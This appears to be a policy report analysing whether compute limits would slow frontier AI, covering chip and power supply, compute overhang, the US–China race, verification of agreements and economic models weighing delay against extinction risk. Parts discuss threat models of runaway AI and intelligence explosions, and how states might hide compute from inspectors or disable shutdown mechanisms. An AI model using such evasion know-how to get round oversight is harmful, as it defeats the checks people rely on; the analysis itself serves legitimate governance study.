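So far, supply has kept growing quickly despite the shortages. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. Even so, shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

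AI progress did not slow when growth in chip supply fell from its 2023 peak. Time horizons have lengthened faster since then. Reasoning models explain part of this, and OpenAI and Anthropic also increased their compute faster than the world total grew. A large fall in the growth of chip supply can therefore have almost no effect on progress at the frontier, at least while the leading developers can increase their share of the chips.

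Going by usual production times, a memory shortage now means fewer working chips in data centres in only about seven months. Designers can reduce the effect by making chips that get more from each unit of memory and communication. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Measuring supply only in H100-equivalents would miss most of that difference.

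Power shortages delay new sites for longer. ITPro reports that many planned data centres will not open until 2027 or 2028 because they are waiting for grid connections, and that some developers will burn gas on site instead. As with chips, shortages seem to affect the companies at the frontier last. The biggest companies have found enough power to keep expanding, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

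Credit became harder to get in autumn 2026. Mint describes the effect on "neoclouds", newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to buy chips. Nebius's chief executive called some sources of capital "temporarily closed". CoreWeave's shares lost nearly half their value after 6 October, and bonds it issued in September were soon trading at 67 cents on the dollar. The Australian company Firmus withdrew its plan to sell shares to the public.

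Larger companies could still raise money and hurried to do so. Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt, its first such sale since 2017. Oracle raised $20 billion from debt and shares, although it had said in June that it would issue no more debt that year. Businesses are also still buying AI services. Mint cites an estimate that they spent $177 billion on them in the first nine months of 2026, up from $33 billion in all of 2025, and reports that rents for AI servers are still rising.

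The credit squeeze should therefore first reach small cloud companies and the customers who rent from them. It could affect chip orders in 2027 and new buildings in 2028. A frontier developer would be affected earlier if one of its own suppliers ran out of money halfway through a project. If credit also tightened for the largest companies, it could slow compute growth more than any state moratorium, because they pay for most of the world's new capacity.

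### Whether construction already under way lasts until 2028

Praveen Agrawal, who runs OakNorth bank's Indian operations, told NDTV that limits on American data centres were unlikely to slow frontier AI soon, because capacity already under construction should keep progress on track through 2028. He gave no figures and isn't an AI researcher, but his claim can be roughly tested.

The world's AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If AI data centres, including their cooling and other equipment, used about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and this doubled every year, developers would need another 30 gigawatts in 2026, 60 in 2027 and 120 in 2028. Texas has 25 gigawatts under construction. Even if every site there opened on time and served only AI, that capacity would cover about five-sixths of the growth in 2026 and leave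 nothing for 2027. Capacity for 2027 and 2028 would have to come from projects elsewhere or from sites that still need permits or money.

A finished building also adds no compute until it has chips. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy thinks that if Hinojosa leaves permitted projects alone, supply-chain problems such as getting enough chips should worry developers more than her moratorium. Frontier developers could take a larger share of existing chips for a while, but after that they would need total production to speed up. Epoch AI points out that the industry's yearly investment is already close to $1 trillion.

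Agrawal could be right about 2027 if enough sites are under construction outside Texas, but the Texas total alone doesn't support his claim. Whether he is right about 2028 depends on developers starting many new sites soon. A pause on permits that lasted into late 2027 could therefore slow the development of frontier models from 2028 onwards, and by then developers would be unable to make up the lost time quickly.

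### Whether building moves abroad

A company that can't build in one American state will usually try another first. As more states impose limits, other countries become more attractive. Dan Ye, a lecturer in AI quoted by ITPro, expects continued political pressure to push data centres to places such as Canada, which has plentiful hydroelectric power. He also mentions China, but export controls would stop American companies from installing their best chips there.

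There is room for such a move. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects planned outside the United States, Europe and China, about as much as Texas has under construction, although it warns that some may not be completed. The American rule of November 2026 would not prevent such a move. It requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

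The available figures don't yet show a shift away from the United States. The American share of new compute was rising in the first half of 2026, before New York and Texas acted, and a move that began that summer would take years to appear in the data. Even a company that fully replaces a blocked site has to find new land and power and apply for new permits, which could delay the compute by a year or more without reducing the amount eventually built worldwide.

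## What happens when a limit on compute is lifted

Critics of a pause worry that when it ends, developers could jump straight to a much more capable model instead of training several intermediate ones. If a law caps training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods, developers will have far more usable computing power when the law lapses than when it took effect. Researchers call the unused capacity a compute overhang.

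### The argument in the 2023 debate

The open letter of March 2023 asked labs to pause their largest training runs but did not ask anyone to make fewer chips. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the debate that followed, argued that safety researchers need larger models to study. It also argued that pausing temporarily and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely, where AI capabilities rise too quickly for people to find and fix problems along the way.

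Suppose developers would normally take two years to get from today's models to dangerous ones. If a cap on compute first holds them at today's models for two years, and they make the same progress in the four months after it ends, the dangerous models arrive four months later than they would have. Researchers get two extra years with today's models, but only four months, instead of 24, with the models in between.

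Whether that is a bad trade depends on which kind of time is more useful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reply written in August 2023, points out that a pause does net harm only if most progress on alignment must come from studying models close to superhuman ability and the rebound is so fast that researchers end up behind. The reply disputes the second condition.

### How much compute would be waiting

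If installed AI compute triples every year, the stock at the end of a cap lasting *T* years is 3^*T* times what it was at the start:

| Length of the cap | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold |
| 3 years | 27-fold |

The six-month pause in the letter would therefore have left a small overhang. Even the ninefold increase matters less than it sounds, because capability rises more slowly than compute. In the model of Whitfill and his co-authors, a ninefold larger training run lengthens the time horizon 2.7-fold, from 16 hours to about 43. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year during the cap, the horizon would rise to about 118 hours. Without the cap, developers would have reached the same horizon gradually over two years.

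One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* expected a far larger jump. The reader estimated that after a three-year pause, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, better algorithms would multiply that by another 64, and developers would spend eight times as much on their largest runs, for a combined increase of about 32,000 times. The first figure is much too high, because price-performance would less than triple in three years at its usual rate of improvement. With that correction, threefold yearly progress in algorithms and the same eightfold rise in spending, the increase is between 500 and 600 times, which is still a very large step to take at once.

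### What accumulates under each design

When a production quota is lifted, less compute is available because the chips were never made. For example, a stock of 100 units of compute might normally grow to 900 in two years. If a quota holds yearly output at its latest level, about 67 units, the stock reaches only 233. If the quota instead halves what would have been produced, the stock reaches 500. Developers can also use new chips for training as they arrive, so there is no idle stock when the quota ends.

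A compute reserve that holds back half of new chips also leaves 500 units in use, but it has another 400 in storage. Releasing them all at once would multiply usable compute by 1.8, if there were buildings and power for them.

| Design | Chips | Algorithms | Data | Money | Time before a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Pile up in full, serving customers | Keep improving, unless the cap covers experiments | Developers can prepare training data | Developers earn revenue from existing models | Months, for experiments and a training run |
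| Production quota | Few extra chips | Improve more slowly, with fewer chips for experiments | Same | Chipmakers may profit from higher prices | Years, for new factories |
| Compute reserve | Pile up in storage and lose value | Improve more slowly | Same | Public money is tied up in chips | Months or longer, as officials decide |
| Moratorium on data centres | Pile up only if makers keep producing without new sites | Keep improving in existing sites | Same | Developers save what they would have spent on buildings | About two years, for construction |

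The designs that leave the smallest overhang also do the least to stop frontier training at the start. Leahy and Alfour object in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a ban on new American data centres still lets developers build dangerous systems in existing ones or abroad. Their organisation, ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence directly. A government could restrict frontier training from the start and still limit the overhang by combining a training cap with a quota. In the example above, holding chip output at its latest level would reduce the overhang after two years from ninefold to 2.3-fold.

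### How quickly developers could use it

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies mainly that a pause also reduces demand for everything that AI progress needs. Chipmakers would invest less in new factories and designs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the remaining work must be done in sequence, since developers can't debug a very large training run until they have built the cluster and the software for it. The overhang would do net harm only if developers used it up within months, or a year at most.

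Readers answered that a cap on the largest runs would leave most demand for chips in place, because companies would still want to run existing models. That objection is stronger now than in 2023, because businesses spend far more on AI services. If all compute had to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, the chips would keep earning money. Investors might still refuse to fund such rapid growth if they expected no better models for years.

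Serving customers would also slow the rebound somewhat, because a developer that wanted to train on its new chips would have to take them away from paying customers or wait for more. But OpenAI already gives up revenue from customers on the half of its compute that it uses for research and development, so competition would probably push developers to do the same again once a cap ended.

Governments could also lift a limit gradually. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that removing all limits at once would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said supporters of a pause were not proposing this. Suppose a two-year cap leaves a ninefold gap between the compute that exists and the compute developers may use for training. If officials then let the cap rise sixfold a year while the stock keeps tripling, the gap halves every year and closes in a little over three years. Progress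 would be faster than normal during that time, but without a single jump. Officials would have to keep to the schedule through elections and under pressure from companies with idle capacity.

Why a limit ends also matters. *We're not ready*, another essay from the pause debate, supports an American moratorium on training runs larger than today's, even without measures to slow chip production or algorithmic progress. The moratorium would last until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risks. A jump after that would be much less worrying than one after a change of government or the collapse of a treaty.

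### Past cases and possible tests

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The search found no good example of a technology that was interrupted by outside events and then caught up quickly because its inputs had improved in the meantime.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after a pause, though it did not quite get there. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and cars using them raised the record rapidly for two years before another long pause. Jet engines had kept improving while the record stood still because record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for them. AI developers are among the biggest customers for advanced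 chips, so a limit on their compute could slow improvements in chips as well.

Few bans end cleanly enough to show what happens when a limit is lifted. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later, and the rules have stayed tighter than they were before 1974. AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because temporary rules tend to last, and partly because investors and skilled people leave fields that governments restrict.

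When AI Impacts posted *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as an example. The treaties limited warship building while aircraft kept improving. By one set of figures, the US Navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The study's author found the data unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. Most of the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern, and the American expansion was probably due more to the war than to the end of the treaties.

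The historical record makes a large jump less likely, but it may not apply to AI. One reader of the AI Impacts study objected that progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. AI progressed rapidly after researchers adopted graphics chips, which fits that objection, although no government had been restricting the chips.

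Limits now in place could provide better evidence. If Anthropic's next frontier model arrives six weeks late, as its postponed training would imply, what the company accumulated during the delay will not have helped it catch up. But that would be only one model and a short delay. Sales of H200 chips to China could provide a larger test if they greatly increased Chinese developers' compute. For a cap on training, chip orders would be the most useful early sign, because a sharp fall after the cap was announced would mean a much smaller overhang when it ended.

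### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, countries would restrict new algorithms but keep building data centres, so the overhang would grow for a decade. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, about five times faster:

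speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute)

An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range, but even a much weaker effect would leave little time to react. Banned algorithms would add to the danger, because companies would already have published them and a country that broke the deal could use them all at once.

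How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could not make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, building those data centres could create a new danger.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal, so if the deal broke down, both would return to roughly the compute they started with. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres within the other's reach,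 with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Seizing a data centre there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one in Virginia.

The idea resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a year earlier. In their version, rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Plan A would have countries prepare in advance by making their own data centres easy to destroy.

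Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the offender could have finished its model or copied it elsewhere. It could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to guard the sites. Plan A tries to speed up detection by publishing research logs in real time so rival companies and foreign governments can check them.

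An even bigger problem is that a country might not carry out the threat. If it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would expect to lose its own. To stop the rival from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would then cause a catastrophe.

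Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be high, because otherwise countries would destroy each other's compute over trade disputes. With a high cost, they would act only against something they feared more than economic ruin. He accepts that they might hesitate if the other side had a plausible but mistaken argument that its project was safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing the standoff in detail but including almost nothing on how the countries would make decisions. Without agreed rules on what counts as a violation, governments would have to decide during the crisis. By Forethought's figures, they would have two weeks to do so in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

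Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A. Countries would stop building chips and data centres but let algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, they would need years to build the extra compute. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but sees two drawbacks: nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and the safest designs may need ten times as much compute as the most efficient ones. New algorithms could also leak to secret projects more easily than data centres could.

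Forethought's strongest reason for freezing hardware first is that governments could lift the freeze later. They can allow more data centres if algorithms prove too hard to control, but to undo a decade of construction they would have to persuade companies to demolish some of the most valuable property in the world.

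## Whether rivals would overtake a country that slows down

Critics of both pauses and pacing warn that a country that restricts its own compute will lose the lead to a rival that doesn't. If the United States halted frontier training and China carried on, Chinese developers would eventually build the dangerous models that American developers would have built, so the halt would delay the risk only until China caught up. The United States would then have little influence over how safely others build the most capable AI, no equally capable models to defend itself with, and less revenue to pay for a recovery.

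The objection that rivals would overtake a country that slows down is stronger if AI is close to improving itself. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's speed, and a country that lost it might never catch up. The objection is weaker if nobody could control the resulting system. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it. If MIRI is right, a country would gain nothing by building it first.

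### How Washington and Beijing argue

President Trump rejects any slowdown on these grounds. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that in September he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. In November he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government would not allow any global regulation that restrained the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, calls the American lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use against computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

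Dario Amodei also thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he concludes that the United States should hold China back while its own developers slow down. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Trump's officials disagree about chip sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump wants to sell only older chips, and says China will make its own if it can't buy them.

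Because Amodei combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, Chinese officials could dismiss the whole proposal as an attempt to keep China behind. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". China's government has its own version of the race argument. Chen Yixin, a senior security official quoted by The Korea Times, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure.

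China might still slow down for its own reasons. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that China has begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, even as its government promotes AI as an engine of growth. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. As of mid-2025, it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear equipped to test frontier models. This evidence shows that influential Chinese experts worry about the risks, but not that their government would slow AI development to reduce them.

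### How far behind China is

Published estimates put the gap at several months, but they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | The American lead in raw capabilities |
| AI Futures Project | About a year | The time China would need to catch up if the United States halted |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | How far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models |
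| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models | 4 to 7 months | The lag on cyber tasks |

Epoch AI's figure is only a rough guide to China's position. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, but they may keep others private, and some open-weight models come from elsewhere. Comparisons of released models also leave out models that developers use only internally. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than it looks. A lag on cyber tasks is weak evidence of a lag in other abilities, though it matters to a government worried about attacks.

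China is further behind in compute than in models. Even counting the chips its companies rent abroad, it has less than a fifth as much AI compute as the United States. If its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, China will need about 17 months to reach the amount the United States has today. Chinese models trail by much less than that, so something besides the amount of compute is probably helping them. Chinese developers may be learning from American models, using their chips more efficiently, or concentrating them on fewer projects.

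### Whether an American slowdown would slow China too

The AI Futures Project argues that much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they distil American models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. If American progress stopped, Chinese companies would have no new American work to copy.

The group's two estimates imply how much this matters. If China took a year to make up 4 to 8 months of progress, it would be moving at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. Other speeds give other results:

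months to catch up = *L* / (*v* − *s*)

*L* is the American lead in months. *v* is how fast China advances without new American work to copy, and *s* is how fast the United States advances, both as fractions of today's pace. With a six-month lead:

| China's speed on its own | United States halts | United States at quarter speed | United States at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
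| Three-quarters speed | 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months | Never |

If the United States only slowed down, Chinese companies would still have some new models to copy, so they would close the gap somewhat sooner than this. But they could not take the lead by copying alone.

Nobody has measured *v* directly. Chinese developers publish efficient methods of their own, and a company that copies today because copying is cheap might invent more if it had to. Beijing could also respond to an American slowdown by spending more on AI, especially if officials thought China could now win. Investors and researchers who wanted to be at the frontier might also move to China.

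The reply also assumes that American companies would leave less for others to copy, but whether they would depends on the rules. If American companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, Chinese companies could keep distilling the existing American models until their own were nearly as good. If American companies had to publish their safety research, Chinese companies would also get any capability improvements it contained. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks the United States has more reason to publish algorithms under an international agreement than when it slows down alone, unless Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

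The group also says that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. But a new frontier model takes months of experiments and training, so American officials would have to act while their country was still ahead. They would rely on estimates of the gap, which differ by several months and could leave out an unreleased Chinese model. A government that kept its clusters, staff and training plans ready could restart sooner, though this would also make it easier to abandon the slowdown for political reasons.

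### How better security changes the result

The American lead matters much less if China can steal the weights of American models. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If they raced to superhuman AI, China might have it almost as soon as they did. The group suggests slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

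Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 12 months away at full speed, and American companies need six months to stop both theft and distillation. Until they do, China can obtain whatever they build. After that, China advances on its own at half speed.

| | Full speed throughout | Half speed until models are secure |
|---|---|---|
| American companies reach the level | Month 12 | Month 15 |
| China reaches the level | Month 18 | Month 24 |
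| American lead | 6 months | 9 months |

The slowdown delays American companies by three months and China by six, because China has made less progress by the time copying stops. But if China could advance at full speed without American help, it would reach the level in month 12, three months before the slower American companies. If security never improved, the United States would have no lead whether or not its companies slowed down.

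Protecting the weights would not stop distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Companies would have to control who uses their best models or delay releasing them to prevent it, and they would lose revenue either way. A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. China could obtain a model equal to the best American one but run far fewer copies of it, so chip controls would remain useful after a theft.

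### What an agreement would have to verify

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, but years or even decades through an agreement with China. Under such an agreement, each government would need to know how many chips the other had, where they were and what they were used for.

| What a government needs to know | What is available in 2026 | What people have proposed |
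|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Customs records, company reports and estimates of factory output | A register of all large clusters, and supervision of new chips from the factory onwards |
| Location | Satellite images and signs of heavy power use, for large sites | Inspections by the rival country or an international body |
| Use | Auditors inside companies that admit them, and national intelligence | Network taps, software proofs, and data centres refitted to allow only inference |

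METR's access to Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a frontier company from within. The AI Futures Project thinks government-backed auditors with that kind of access would be enough to enforce rules inside one country. To enforce rules between countries, auditors would have to detect cheating by a state that controlled the building, the staff and perhaps the supply of equipment.

Software could provide additional evidence. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can confirm what code it is running. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its computing without revealing the model or the data. The AI Futures Project expects these checks to be hard for companies to defeat without physically tampering with their own machines. A state would have more opportunity to tamper, so the group also wants engineers to develop checks built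 into hardware.

One such check is a network tap, a device that monitors traffic between chips, which is usually heavier during training than during inference. But developers also use inference to produce training data, so a site that never trained a model could still help someone build one. A data centre refitted to allow only inference would have the same weakness unless inspectors also knew who received the results.

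If two governments signed an agreement before these tools were ready, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips to reassure each other. That would cost far more than a pause that left existing models running, and would probably make them less willing to sign.

### How much undeclared compute would matter

Some chips would probably stay outside any agreement. The AI Futures Project calls these "dark compute" and recommends acting now to keep their number small. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to complete a large training run at half their rated speed:

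| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

Under the MIRI agreement, which bans training above 10^24 operations, even 1,000 hidden chips would be a serious breach. They would matter much less under a pacing agreement that let declared developers use millions of chips, because the hidden project would fall further behind.

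Current estimates aren't accurate enough to rule out hidden sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by over a million H100-equivalents, so a Chinese declaration could omit 100,000 and still look plausible. The smuggled chips are unlikely to be in one place, though, and a large hidden cluster would need as much power as a declared one. China would have the same problem checking a US declaration. If the United States holds 72% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, a declaration that was 1% too low would omit about 140,000.

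The danger from a given number of hidden chips would also grow if algorithms kept improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 chips could do after two years what 90,000 can do today. An agreement that lasted decades would therefore need either steadily better inspections or limits on algorithm research.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about limiting it. They held their first dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements,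 which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, suggests in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the talks should also settle how quickly a country must report an incident and what happens if it doesn't. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not show how much compute either country had.

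Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and China threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

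The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's vaguer account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

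Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, days after rejecting global restraints on the technology. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would affect the pace of development. The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

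In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is willing to talk partly out of confidence that the United States is ahead. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. An agreement that froze the present gap would therefore appeal more to the United States than to China, which might ask for access to better chips in return for agreeing.

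## Whether the time gained is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster enough to outweigh the benefits it postpones or prevents. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent all of those deaths if it went well, but might instead kill everyone. During a one-year delay, 60 million people would then die whom AI could have saved. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million.

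That example counts only people now alive and assumes the largest possible medical benefit. Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| Same, but AI built now has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| AI would give each person who now dies ten more years | 0.19 points |
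| AI would prevent every death, and ten future people count for each person alive | 0.07 points |
| AI would prevent every death and end other dangers that have a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone | 0.85 points |

The second figure is lower because an AI that kills everyone prevents no deaths, so the expected loss of life from waiting is smaller when the risk is high. The fourth figure counts years of life instead of lives. The delay loses 600 million years of life, while a catastrophe takes about 40 years from each of 8 billion people. Counting future people lowers the threshold because they lose everything in a catastrophe but almost nothing if AI arrives a year late.

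A small reduction in the risk of death from AI could make up for the economic growth lost to a delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. If AI would raise output by 7%, a one-year delay would cost less than $7,000 per American, which a 0.07 percentage point fall in risk would offset. Jones also finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk makes sense in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. Governments could therefore reduce some of the risk by spending money as well as by delaying AI.

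### Growth against the risk of extinction

An earlier paper by the same economist, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might end the world. Each year of use raises consumption at rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years:

consumption = *c₀* × e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−*δT*)

The society should stop when:

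*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a person's yearly consumption. It is about six in the United States, where people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, is ten. People should then keep using AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

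How long the society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, well-being has an upper limit however rich people become, and the society stops after four and a half years with a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, it should never start in either case. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so how much the results change with the assumptions matters more than any single result.

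In a second model, the society chooses once between adopting AI for good and never using it. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting:

| *γ* | 10% yearly growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

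With *γ* at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate directly offsets it.

Caring more about the future can also push the answer in either direction. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. The second result seems to contradict the break-even example, where counting future people favoured waiting. But Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, so refusing it would deprive every later generation of a longer life, which a delay of a few years would not do. The result is therefore evidence against a permanent ban but has little bearing on a pause.

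Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, includes it by modelling a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with growth of 30% a year under AI and 2% without it. The pause is worthwhile only if *γ* is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. By Jones's rule, a society with *γ* at 2 would run this AI for about five years, so the larger cut would lower its total risk by only half a percentage point. With *γ* at 1, it would run the AI for 80 years, and the same cut would lower its total risk by nearly four points. Houlden also tried to calculate the best length for a pause, but later found an error in the code. The corrected version favours pausing in some cases where the original did not.

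### Learning before it is too late to go back

Jones's society knows how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the danger over time and can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the largest damage, *L*, at which a sector should adopt it. With *Q* for the new technology's productivity relative to the old one, the condition is:

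*L* = *α* + (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) × [(*α* − 1/*Q*)/(*μλη*) − (1/*Q*)/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *α* | How well the new technology suits the sector |
| *μ* | Probability, on present evidence, that the technology can cause a disaster |
| *λ* | Yearly chance of the disaster if it is possible |
| *η* | Chance that the sector cannot return to the old technology afterwards |
| *ρ* | Discount rate |
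| *g*ₙ, *g*ₒ | Growth rates of the new and old technologies |

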